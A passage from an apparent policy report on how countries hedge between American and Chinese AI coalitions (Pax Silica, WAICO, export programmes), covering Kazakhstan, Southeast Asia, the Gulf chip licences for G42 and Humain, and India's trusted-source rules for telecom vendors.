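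Members of Pax Silica can expect joint projects and investment in return, but they have seen little of either so far. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* finds few tangible results, among them a training scheme with Stanford University and a plan to verify cargo passing through Panama. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

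In June, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, they aim to champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to put growth ahead of strict regulation, which is a little stronger than the text. The statement does not ban any particular rule, and a government could argue that independent testing helps to produce the "secure and trusted" AI that the statement also supports. But a developer that objects to a testing rule can now point out that the government signed the statement.

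Under the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, companies form consortia to offer full-stack packages that must include cybersecurity measures. The Commerce Department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the department named the first 33 consortia, as Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the American government's new term for AI.) American officials will offer the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". The chosen consortia get faster export licence reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

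*What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (GPPi, 2026) reports that the programme's packages can't include Chinese suppliers or Chinese open-weight models, and that American products must normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value. These rules bind the sellers, so a ministry could buy a package and still download Qwen, although it would also be paying for an American model. GPPi warns that Washington could go further and sell restricted chips only to countries that buy American technology at every layer. Countries that need those chips could then no longer combine American technology at one layer with Chinese technology at another. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* proposes a step in that direction, a single licensing process for AI chips linked to the programme.

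A state that wants to buy from both countries may prefer the programme's second phase, which opened on 30 November. Companies can now apply for support for a single deal, and the U.S. Department of Commerce only requires them to cover the layers that deal needs. A government could therefore order American chips alone and choose its own model, as long as the department doesn't attach new conditions.

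China's counterpart is WAICO, an intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Brunei, Vietnam, Togo, Iran and Sudan signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). WAICO had 38 founding members by November, but China was the first to approve the agreement, so the organisation has barely begun its work (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

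Beijing offers developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and promotes Chinese open-weight models as an affordable alternative to American ones. It doesn't seem to require them to deal only with China, since it accepted Kazakhstan as a founding member three weeks after Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica.

| Arrangement | What a country gets | What it agrees to | Safety duties for AI developers |
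|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica declaration | Joint projects and investment, few so far | A non-binding aim to use only "trusted" networks and data centres | None |
| AI opportunity statement | Cooperation on energy, chips and research | Non-binding support for "pro-growth" regulation | None |
| American AI Exports Program | Ready-made packages, perhaps with federal financing | Packages without Chinese suppliers or models | Cybersecurity measures only |
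| WAICO | Training, and a seat in a body on AI governance | A founding agreement that most members have yet to approve | Safety is a general aim |

WAICO comes closest to a safety obligation, because its members want AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the agreement contains no test, incident report or deadline that would make this aim binding. The American side has given security more attention than safety. Ten Pax Silica members agreed in San Francisco on 15 November to set up five working groups, with one on technology security and resilience and none on how AI models behave. A government that joins either side, or both, still has to write its own safety requirements and get suppliers to accept them.

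### The draft letter

State Department officials drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." They wrote that a country could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with it. The draft had no date and didn't name China, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*.

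*The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes an American official explaining the reasoning. The official found it hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining an initiative that China had designed to advance a rival one. On this view, a government that cooperates with Beijing on AI is a less reliable partner for Washington on everything to do with AI.

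The argument has some force where technology from one partner can leak to another. If Washington lets a country import tens of thousands of advanced chips, it relies on that country's government to stop local companies from passing them on, and a government that is courting Beijing may be slower to act. But chip smuggling doesn't depend on a country joining WAICO. Singapore has belonged to Pax Silica since it began and was one of the ten signatories in San Francisco. A day later, the Commerce Department put Singapore on its new list of five likely diversion routes, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. American officials evidently think a country can be both a trusted supply-chain partner and a risky destination for chips.

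Reuters described another American motive, which is to deprive China of resources in the AI race. This is a more coherent reason to demand exclusivity, because a coalition can't withhold minerals and technology from China if its members also supply them. But members would have to give up much more. Kazakhstan would have to give up part of its trade with neighbouring China as well as a seat in Shanghai.

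China's embassy in Washington replied that such actions would "only stifle global AI advances". Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies went further in Qi and Yin's *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times. He accused Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" to split the world market in two, and predicted that other countries would bear the cost. His point about cost is fair, since a country that can buy from only one side loses its cheaper or better option at some layer of the AI stack. But Beijing is itself weighing restrictions on foreign access to some of China's leading models.

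The State Department had not sent the letter by 9 November, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion piece in the Astana Times. It is hard to tell whether the leak alone changed anyone's behaviour. WAICO grew from 29 founding members to 38, but at least five of the nine newcomers signed before the leak. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco declaration, but neither did most other members of Pax Silica.

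Like the bargaining example, the draft letter threatened a penalty for merely keeping a second supplier available, but the penalty was small. A country excluded from Pax Silica would lose its share of a fund that may not have any money yet. Refusing chip licences would hurt far more, but the reported draft did not threaten that.

### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan's AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026 and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Kazakhstan has critical minerals that the United States wants, and China is its neighbour and one of its main trading partners (Haidar, 2026, *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*).

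Kazakhstan depends on American companies for hardware. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and it had to wait for an American export licence before launching the first, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. In June 2026 the AI ministry and the telecom company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a site in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. The minister says the site will hold 100,000 Nvidia chips and cost $10 billion.

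Kazakhstan has alternatives if it objects to something about a model, though not if it objects to a condition on chips. Two Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, build on parameters that Meta published, and the Chinese developer 01.AI helped create AlemLLM, another national model. OpenAI also provides licences for teachers.

The Ekibastuz site is Kazakhstan's largest potential gain, but so far it is mostly a plan. If all 100,000 chips were GB300s, their total processing performance would be about 6 billion, more than seven times the basic limit that the abandoned three-tier rule would have set for the whole country until the end of 2027. Kazakhstan signed the agreements the same month it joined Pax Silica, which suggests a connection, although American interest in its minerals is older than the group. Business continued after the leak, and on 2 October Kazakhtelecom, Firebird's Kazakh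 company and another partner signed an initial agreement to build a data centre.

Washington can still stop the project, because exporters need an American licence to ship advanced chips to Kazakhstan. The November rule on remote access also limits how far the site could serve both sides. An operator with 100,000 GB300s could rent fewer than 200 of them (less than 0.2%) to Chinese companies before needing another licence.

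Kazakhstan has also gained some standing. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping at the Shanghai conference in July and spoke ahead of the UN Secretary-General. In November he and King Abdullah II of Jordan hosted a summit on AI security in Kazakhstan. Hosting gives Kazakhstan a say in what governments discuss, but it doesn't bind any supplier.

Kazakhstan's own AI law, in force since 18 January 2026, imposes a safety requirement by making owners of AI systems label synthetic content, so that people can recognise artificial images, voices and text. American companies own most of the popular tools for making this content, and the Astana Times piece describes labelling and deepfakes as matters that Kazakhstan still has to negotiate with them. On 29 September, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia signed the Washington Model, a set of voluntary rules for safe AI development,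 at the White House. Kazakhstan has offered to help promote these rules abroad, but nothing suggests that Kazakh demands played a part in the companies' decision to accept them.

Chinese suppliers should find Kazakhstan's labelling rule easy to accept. Chinese law has required companies to label synthetic content in China since September 2025, so they already have the tools, and agreeing would not set a burdensome precedent. Even so, 01.AI has not publicly agreed to label content, or to any other safety term, at Kazakhstan's request.

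The American government wants Kazakhstan's minerals, so Kazakhstan can hope to trade them for export licences. But OpenAI and Google don't need the minerals, and a country of about 20 million people is a small market for them. To get a safety term in exchange for its minerals, Kazakhstan would have to persuade American officials to press American companies on its behalf, at a time when those officials are asking other countries for lighter regulation.

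Kazakhstan probably won't give up its Chinese partners just to remain in Pax Silica. Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, told Haidar that much would depend on how far Washington was prepared to go.

### Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia

Singapore is the most closely aligned with Washington of the three, at least on paper. It helped to found Pax Silica and isn't known to have joined WAICO. But in 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model that builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The programme can download Qwen without signing anything, so membership of an American-led group has not stopped Singapore from mixing across layers.

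Indonesia, by contrast, is a founding member of WAICO and was not on the list of Pax Silica members in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026). It has faced no obvious penalty. According to Bean, the State Department's cargo verification plans would even extend the Panama system to Indonesia in a second phase.

Malaysia, which was also missing from the June list, drew a quick American response when it announced a plan to use Chinese chips. On 19 May 2025, six days after the American guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, deputy communications minister Teo Nie Ching said Malaysia would deploy 3,000 Ascend processors by 2026 as part of a national AI project. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, publicly cited the announcement as evidence that Chinese AI technology was spreading. Within a day Teo's office withdrew her remarks, and the trade ministry described the project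 as a private company's initiative.

There is no sign that Malaysia was using Huawei to get better terms from Nvidia. If it had been, the retreat would have shown Nvidia that the threat was empty. Malaysia then did more of what Washington wanted. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit to re-export American AI chips, and in October it signed the trade deal that aligned it with American export controls. These steps may have delayed a licence requirement, but they did not prevent one.

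The November rule requires licences for all three countries and for Kazakhstan. Washington has therefore treated a founder of the American group Pax Silica, a founder of the Chinese group WAICO, and a member of both as chip risks. Joining Pax Silica has not given a country unrestricted access to chips, and no country has yet lost access for joining WAICO.

Ryan Hass, a former White House official, argued in Fulcrum's *US-China AI Competition* in 2025 that heavy American pressure could push Southeast Asian countries towards Chinese AI. He advised them not to choose technology on the basis of values or ideology. A safety requirement fits this advice if the government tests American and Chinese models in the same way, because it can then deny that it is taking a side. Indonesia and Malaysia took a similar approach in January 2026, when they blocked the American chatbot Grok because of what it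 did.

### Pressure against foreign AI rules

American officials have also discouraged regulation. Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The executive order behind the Exports Program directs the Secretary of State to help partner countries adopt "pro-innovation" regulation and to study foreign rules that make American products less competitive. The America First Policy Institute expects official support for the consortia to include dissuading foreign governments from "burdensome" regulation. An American diplomat helping to sell a package to a ministry may therefore also have instructions to argue against the rules the ministry wants to apply to it.

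Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, opposes "digital sovereignty" and prefers "innovation sovereignty". He argues that digital sovereignty leads countries to duplicate each other's investments, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). Duplication costs money, but some duplication also gives a buyer an alternative when a foreign government cuts off a model.

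Washington can press countries harder in trade talks, where it can threaten tariffs, and hedging states have made concessions there. Indonesia promised in July 2025 to let companies transfer personal data to the United States. Malaysia agreed that October not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, and to consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country that would endanger essential American interests. The promise to consult matters for hedging because it gives Washington a chance to object before Malaysia signs such an agreement with China.

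Allies have faced at least as much pressure over their rules. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. South Korea promised that November that its laws on online platforms would not discriminate against American companies. In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies over the EU's digital rules, and named the French AI developer Mistral as a possible target. The same month, the United States reportedly paused a technology partnership with Britain, partly over its digital tax.

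These disputes were mostly about taxes, data and online platforms. Older trade agreements bear more directly on safety testing. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from demanding a program's source code, or the algorithms written in it, as a condition of sale. Japan accepted a similar clause in a 2019 agreement with the United States. Both agreements let regulators obtain the code for a specific investigation or inspection. A routine evaluation centre like the one in Banbury, with standing access to everything a vendor sells, would be harder to justify under these terms. It is unclear whether the clauses protect a model's parameters, which developers produce by training rather than writing as code. The governments that accepted these clauses were close American partners.

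Hedging therefore doesn't seem to attract more pressure against regulation. Washington has pushed hardest against governments whose rules cost American companies the most money, mainly rich allies with large markets. Hedgers do face more pressure over whom they buy from and which groups they join, as Malaysia and Kazakhstan found. But this comparison may make hedging look safer than it is, because Indonesia, Malaysia and Kazakhstan have asked little of American AI companies so far. If one of them required independent testing of every frontier model, it might well face the same threats as the EU, with a much smaller market to bargain with.

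## What did the Gulf states gain and concede?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia use Chinese telecom equipment and want American AI chips. The state-backed companies leading their AI programmes, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Riyadh, both won American licences for tens of thousands of Nvidia's best chips after promising not to use Huawei hardware. The UAE also agreed to invest in the United States and to let American companies run most of a giant new data-centre campus. But there is no public sign that either country made an American or Chinese supplier test a model for dangers, disclose its failures or make it safer.

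### Huawei's networks and the F-35

Huawei has supplied 5G equipment to both countries since about 2019. The UAE was the first to learn that this could jeopardise an American arms deal. On 20 January 2021, the last day of President Trump's first term, it signed a deal for 50 F-35 stealth fighters as part of a $23 billion arms package. American officials feared that Huawei antennas near air bases could collect data on the aircraft for Beijing. In June 2021, Bloomberg reported that Washington wanted Huawei out of Emirati networks within about four years, before the first jets arrived. Emirati officials said they needed more time and an affordable alternative.

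In December 2021 the UAE suspended the F-35 talks, citing technical requirements, restrictions on how it could use the aircraft, and cost. Earlier that month it had ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. The Rafale lacks the F-35's stealth, and France had been trying to sell it to Abu Dhabi for a decade, so the Huawei dispute wasn't the only reason for the order. Still, having a good alternative made the American terms much easier to refuse, and the UAE kept Huawei and went without the F-35.

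### G42 gives up Chinese hardware

When Washington made a similar demand over AI chips, the UAE had no country like France to turn to. G42 used Huawei equipment and held stakes in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. G42 is also very close to the state. The Associated Press's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) describes it as overseen by the country's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed.

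By late 2023 exporters needed an American licence to ship advanced chips to the UAE. That December Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because "we cannot work with both sides". According to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*, G42 also promised to sell its Chinese investments and build on non-Chinese technology. Two months later it said it had sold the investments. But press reports suggested that the fund that had held them was taken over by Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that Tahnoon chairs. G42 may therefore have cut its Chinese ties more thoroughly than Abu Dhabi did.

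In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. Lim (2024) reported that the White House liked the deal because it sidelined Huawei. The deal came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which drew it up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft (2024) called it binding and said that both companies would comply with American and international laws on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity.

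Reuters reported some of the details that May. G42 had to identify its customers, and Chinese companies couldn't use the technology to train models. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than in Emirati courts. Microsoft therefore supervised G42, and the American government could put pressure on Microsoft because it needed a licence for every shipment of advanced chips.

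G42 gave up its Chinese alternative before it received Nvidia's chips. The Commerce Department was slow to approve the exports even after the Microsoft deal, according to Fortune (2025). G42 had no comparable supplier to go back to, so it depended on American goodwill for almost two years. A buyer in a stronger position would have removed Chinese equipment in stages as the licences arrived.

### The Abu Dhabi campus and the chip licences

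On 15 May 2025, two days after his administration announced the end of the three-tier chip rule, President Trump unveiled plans in Abu Dhabi for a data-centre campus with 5 gigawatts of power. G42 would build it, and American companies would operate most of the computing. Reuters reported preliminary terms that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. Middle East Eye reported that one part of the campus, called Stargate UAE and intended largely for OpenAI, was under construction by November.

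The UAE accepted several conditions, some in the May agreement and others through later licences:

- American cloud companies and other approved providers get the campus's computing power.
- Operators screen their customers so that prohibited users can't reach the chips.
- The UAE brings its national security rules closer to American ones and protects the technology against diversion.
- Companies that receive chips meet American security standards and report to the Commerce Department.
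- The UAE builds or finances data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it gets at home.

The last condition seems to have mattered a great deal, though it has nothing to do with security. The Commerce Department reportedly held back approvals in the summer of 2025 until the Emirati investments were firmer. In October, Bloomberg reported that Washington had approved the first Nvidia exports under the agreement after the UAE planned dollar-for-dollar investments.

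American companies received chip licences first. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department licensed Microsoft to ship Nvidia chips to the UAE under "stringent" safeguards, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). Microsoft attributed earlier licences from the Biden administration largely to its work on meeting American cybersecurity and national security conditions. It plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and the end of the decade, including its stake in G42, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025). Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* presented the licences as an opening for Emirati companies too.

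The September licences covered the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020. An A100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,000, against 60,000 for a GB300, so by that measure Microsoft could bring in only about 5,000 GB300s. Some press reports described the licences as covering tens of thousands of advanced chips, which probably overstates the number.

In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 itself to buy up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent, about seven times as much computing power as Microsoft's licences covered. Humain received the same allocation on the same day. Each allocation comes to 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times what the abandoned three-tier rule would have allowed a whole country without special status by the end of 2027. Both approvals were conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, which American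 officials monitor. Under the American rule of November 2026, new shipments to either country still need a licence.

### What Humain bought

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which manages much of the kingdom's wealth, set up Humain in May 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. As a new company, Humain had no Chinese hardware to remove, so its main concession was a promise about future purchases. In October 2025 its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said he had given American officials detailed guarantees, including that Humain would not buy from Huawei. "I will never do that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). The licence came three weeks later.

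The promise covered only Humain, so the rest of the kingdom could still buy from China. Huawei has run a cloud region in Riyadh since 2023, and the oil company Aramco has spoken openly about using DeepSeek's models. Aramco has a 49% stake in Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

Humain has announced far more hardware than it has paid for. In November 2025 it announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States over three years. It also has deals with two other American chip designers: a $10 billion agreement with AMD for 500 megawatts of computing over five years, and a partnership with Qualcomm. Amazon agreed to supply Humain with both Nvidia's chips and Amazon's own AI chips (Amazon 2025).

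The expansion Humain announced in October 2026 was much smaller, at 84 megawatts and about 27,000 Nvidia chips (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026; summarised in EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026).

| Phase | Power | Approximate chips | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, starting in late 2026 | 14 MW | 6,000 | Not stated |
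| Rubin, target June 2027 | 50 MW | 15,000 | An unnamed American customer |
| Rubin, target July or August 2027 | 20 MW | 6,000 | Humain's cloud service |

Assuming that the 21,000 Rubin chips draw equal power, more than half of the chips would serve an American company. Both Rubin phases still depend on final agreements. In November 2026 a Saudi state fund lent Humain up to $293 million for chips drawing about 25 megawatts and up to $373 million for grid connections that could supply 1 gigawatt. Nexithon Technologies takes this as a bet that electricity will become scarcer than chips.

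Buying from Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Amazon should help Humain bargain over price and delivery. It does not protect Humain from US export restrictions, because all four companies are American and the same department licenses their exports.

Humain has many more sources of models. It has agreed to host models from Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, and is working with the French developer Mistral on models for cybersecurity and voice in a deal worth hundreds of millions of euros. Its platform, Humain Node, lets business customers swap one model for another while keeping the same computing, data and security arrangements, according to Middle East AI News (2026). Because switching takes almost no effort or expense, Humain could demand evidence of testing from every developer that wants a place on the platform, but it has not announced such a condition.

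### A Saudi model on a Chinese base

The Chinese part of Humain's business is humain-m3, an Arabic model with 428 billion parameters that it announced on 3 September 2026. Humain commissioned it from the Shanghai developer MiniMax, which further trained its own open-weight model, M3, on more than a trillion tokens (word fragments) of Arabic text, GDN Online reported. MiniMax finished the work within three months of M3's launch.

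Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”* (2026) gives Humain's own results on seven public Arabic tests. The new model averaged 89.4, well above the original M3 (about 80.3) and slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (both 87.3). Humain therefore got a Chinese supplier to change a model. It asked for better Arabic, paid for it, and could check the result with public tests. The bargaining example suggests that Humain could have included a safety requirement in the same order, at a price.

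Humain may even have made safety training a term of the humain-m3 commission. It opened the model to developers as a preview and said it would release the parameters after safety training, which it expected to finish in October. Neither company appears to have announced a release by early December. If Humain did require the training, this would be the only known case of a Gulf buyer requiring a supplier to work on a model's safety. But developers normally do safety training late in building a model without any customer asking, and neither company has explained who would do it or what standard the model had to meet.

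The known terms favour MiniMax. Humain plans to publish the model under MiniMax's own licence. According to SemiAnalysis's summary of that licence, commercial users must display the words "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify the company, and any business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs MiniMax's written permission. Humain may have negotiated better terms for itself, but a large Saudi bank would need permission from Shanghai-based MiniMax to use the model commercially, even though a Saudi company commissioned it.

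In *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, published by China's state-run Global Times, Liu (2026) quotes an analyst who says the Saudi partner gets infrastructure it can control and upgrade. He is partly right, because nobody can remotely shut down a copy that Humain holds. But holding a copy doesn't guarantee control over what the model does, and Humain relied on MiniMax to build it.

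American conditions on hardware have not stopped either Gulf company from using Chinese models. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The remote-access rule of November 2026 probably wouldn't prevent a second humain-m3 either, even if MiniMax trained it on American chips in Riyadh. DeepSeek's V3 needed about 2.8 million chip-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters in use at a time. Humain-m3 uses about 23 billion at a time, so at the same efficiency a trillion tokens would take

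2.8 million × (1 ÷ 14.8) × (23 ÷ 37) ≈ 118,000 chip-hours.

A cluster of 760 H100s, roughly the most a Chinese company can rent before the operator needs a licence, could do this in about a week. Real projects need more time for trial runs and the training that follows, but the work would still fit under the threshold.

### Who wrote each requirement

| Requirement | Who wrote it | Whom it binds | Kind |
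|---|---|---|---|
| Remove Chinese hardware (2023) | G42, under American pressure | G42 | Security |
| Assurance agreement (2024) | G42 and Microsoft, consulting both governments | Both companies | Mostly security, with a general commitment to responsible AI |
| American operators and customer screening (2025) | Both governments, mainly to meet American concerns | The UAE, G42 and other operators | Security |
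| Matching investment (2025) | Both governments, at American insistence | The UAE | Commercial |
| No purchases from Huawei (2025) | Humain, in guarantees to American officials | Humain | Security |
| Security and reporting terms in chip licences (2025) | The Commerce Department | Microsoft, G42 and Humain | Security |
| Attribution and permission (2026) | MiniMax | Users of M3 and humain-m3 | Commercial |
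| Safety training before release (2026) | Humain announced it; its origin is unclear | Unclear | Safety |

Almost all the security terms protect American technology from China, and the Gulf side carries them out. The assurance agreement is the main exception, because it also binds an American supplier. In *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi’s G42 to Accelerate AI Development* (PR Newswire, 2024), Microsoft and G42 both committed to "world-leading standards in AI safety and security". According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, the agreement's subjects include cybersecurity, data protection, export controls and responsible AI governance.

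The UAE's government helped shape this agreement, so it deserves some credit for the safety language. But the companies have not announced any test that Microsoft must run, fault it must report, or model it must withhold. Microsoft already had its own internal standard for responsible AI before the deal, so a general promise to act responsibly probably required little change. Outsiders also can't check whether either company has kept the promise.

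The Gulf governments may not have wanted much more on safety than they got. G42 and Humain both buy and sell AI, and the Saudi crown prince chairs Humain. A Saudi regulator that demanded independent testing would slow down its own government's flagship company. The Saudi and Emirati governments are also in a hurry, since each wants to become a regional centre for AI before the other. They would probably value a promise that Washington won't cut off chips or models more than incident reports, but neither has announced that it obtained such a promise.

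Abu Dhabi gained some control over its data. Its government uses Microsoft's cloud through an extra layer of software from Core42, a G42 company. The software restricts where sensitive data can go, which improves the buyer's security, but G42 had to build it itself.

### Did China's offer win the chips?

American officials often defended the Gulf sales by pointing to China. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that refusing to sell would push the Gulf states towards Huawei. If this fear decided the matter, the option of buying from China got the Gulf states the chips, even though neither company had to threaten to use it. The timing partly supports this, because the large approvals came only after an administration that accepted the argument took office.

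The argument's weakness is that Huawei had few chips to sell abroad. A Gulf government that turned to Huawei in 2025 would have had a tiny fraction of the computing power it wanted and risked losing access to Nvidia. The fear could have been about later years, when Huawei may have more to offer, but in that case it gave the Gulf states only a little leverage at the time.

The evidence only partly supports the opposite explanation, that the chips came only because the buyers had given up Chinese hardware. G42 and Humain both renounced Huawei before their licences arrived, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia still have Huawei equipment in their 5G networks. In the same week that Humain got its approval, Trump agreed to sell F-35s to Saudi Arabia, although its Huawei networks resemble those that had caused problems for the F-35 sale to the UAE. G42 also waited 23 months for a licence after renouncing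 Huawei, so doing so was clearly not enough by itself.

Washington approved the same quantity for G42 and Humain on the same day, although G42 had worked with Chinese companies for years and had equipment to remove, while Humain had none. The amounts would probably have differed if Washington had based them on the risk of losing a buyer to China. The equal approvals look more like a standard bargain in which each company kept Huawei out and its government brought money.

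The Gulf states had increased their investment pledges. In March 2025 the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and that May Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion, which it later raised to almost $1 trillion. These totals cover whole economies, and much of the money may never arrive, but the matching requirement for data centres was more specific. Nvidia, Microsoft and other American companies also wanted the sales.

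The Emirati deal may also have involved private interests. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that MGX, an investment firm that Tahnoon chairs, had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family, to pay for a $2 billion investment. World Liberty had announced the payment two weeks before the campus agreement. The newspaper found no evidence that either deal was explicitly offered in return for the other, and the White House denied any conflict of interest.

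Renouncing Huawei was probably necessary for each company to get the chips, but the investment and the change of administration better explain when the chips came and how many. On this view, G42's Chinese equipment did help it, because giving up the equipment was a concession that Washington valued, but G42 can't make that concession again. Humain is in a similar position because it has promised never to buy from Huawei.

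Saudi Arabia still has electricity that American companies want, and one of them is the customer for 50 of Humain's next 84 megawatts. As host, the kingdom can set terms for that customer through permits for land, power and buildings, and it could require incident reports. But Saudi regulators published a draft law in April 2025 that would do nearly the opposite, letting some data centres in the kingdom operate under a foreign country's laws in order to attract them.

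## What security terms has India imposed on foreign suppliers?

India has set stricter security terms for foreign technology companies than the Gulf states have, mostly for its own reasons. Telecom vendors must disclose who owns them and who makes their components, and camera makers must pass tests in Indian laboratories. These terms have kept Huawei out of India's 5G networks and stopped China's largest camera makers from legally selling new models there. But India has asked much less of the companies that sell it AI chips and models.

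### Trusted sources in telecom

In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on the border in Ladakh, and at least 24 died. The next month India required companies from countries that share its land border to register with the government before bidding for public contracts. The clause didn't name China, but Das Gupta (2021) reported in *China's Huawei Technologies seeks access to 'trusted' source portal* that it effectively kept Chinese vendors out of the 4G contract of BSNL, the state-owned operator.

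Procurement rules don't bind private operators, so the government changed their licences. The Department of Telecommunications' *Amendment to the Unified License for procurement of Telecommunication equipment* (2021) allowed operators to connect only "trusted products" to their networks from 15 June 2021. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, who works under the National Security Adviser, decides which kinds of equipment the rule covers and approves the vendors and their products. The coordinator can also list companies that operators may not buy from.

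An operator that wants new equipment enters the product and the vendor on a government portal. According to Das Gupta, the vendor must then name its ten largest shareholders, through three levels of ownership, and report any ownership changes in the previous three years. It must say who makes each active component and which country controls the intellectual property. For software, it must identify the owner, the subcontractors and the country that updates will come from. A committee of senior security officials uses these answers to decide whether to trust the product.

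The rule did not exclude Huawei by name, and Huawei asked for access to the portal in the month it opened. But the government had already left it out of the 5G trials, approving Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung in May without mentioning Huawei or ZTE, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronews (2021). China's embassy expressed "concern and regret". By November the coordinator had approved Ericsson, Nokia, Cisco and the Indian company Tejas, among others (Indian Infrastructure's *Seven-eight vendors receive the approval as trusted sources from the NCSC* (2021)). Huawei and ZTE still had no approval in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *跟风美国！印度拟强拆中国厂商电信设备* (2026).

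An unannounced ban is harder for Beijing to retaliate against. European governments recently dropped a plan to designate countries for fear of such retaliation, and India got much the same result without designating anyone. But a vendor can't fix faults it hasn't been told about. British inspectors told Huawei which flaws to repair, and it repaired them. India has made no comparable list public, so its rule removed Huawei's new 5G equipment without making any of Huawei's products safer.

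The rule also let operators keep their old equipment. They could maintain and update it, and could upgrade it with the coordinator's permission. This may explain how Vodafone Idea, an operator with a large Chinese-built network, could still award ZTE a contract for optical equipment in 2023, as reported in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Vodafone Idea (Vi) to launch 5G services “soon”*. In August 2026 the Home Ministry was studying whether to make operators remove their older Chinese equipment but had not decided, according to Free Press Journal's *India Mulls Replacing Legacy Chinese Telecom Equipment, Seeks Cost Estimates From Telcos*. Industry insiders estimated that removal would cost Vodafone Idea and its larger competitor Airtel up to $3 billion.

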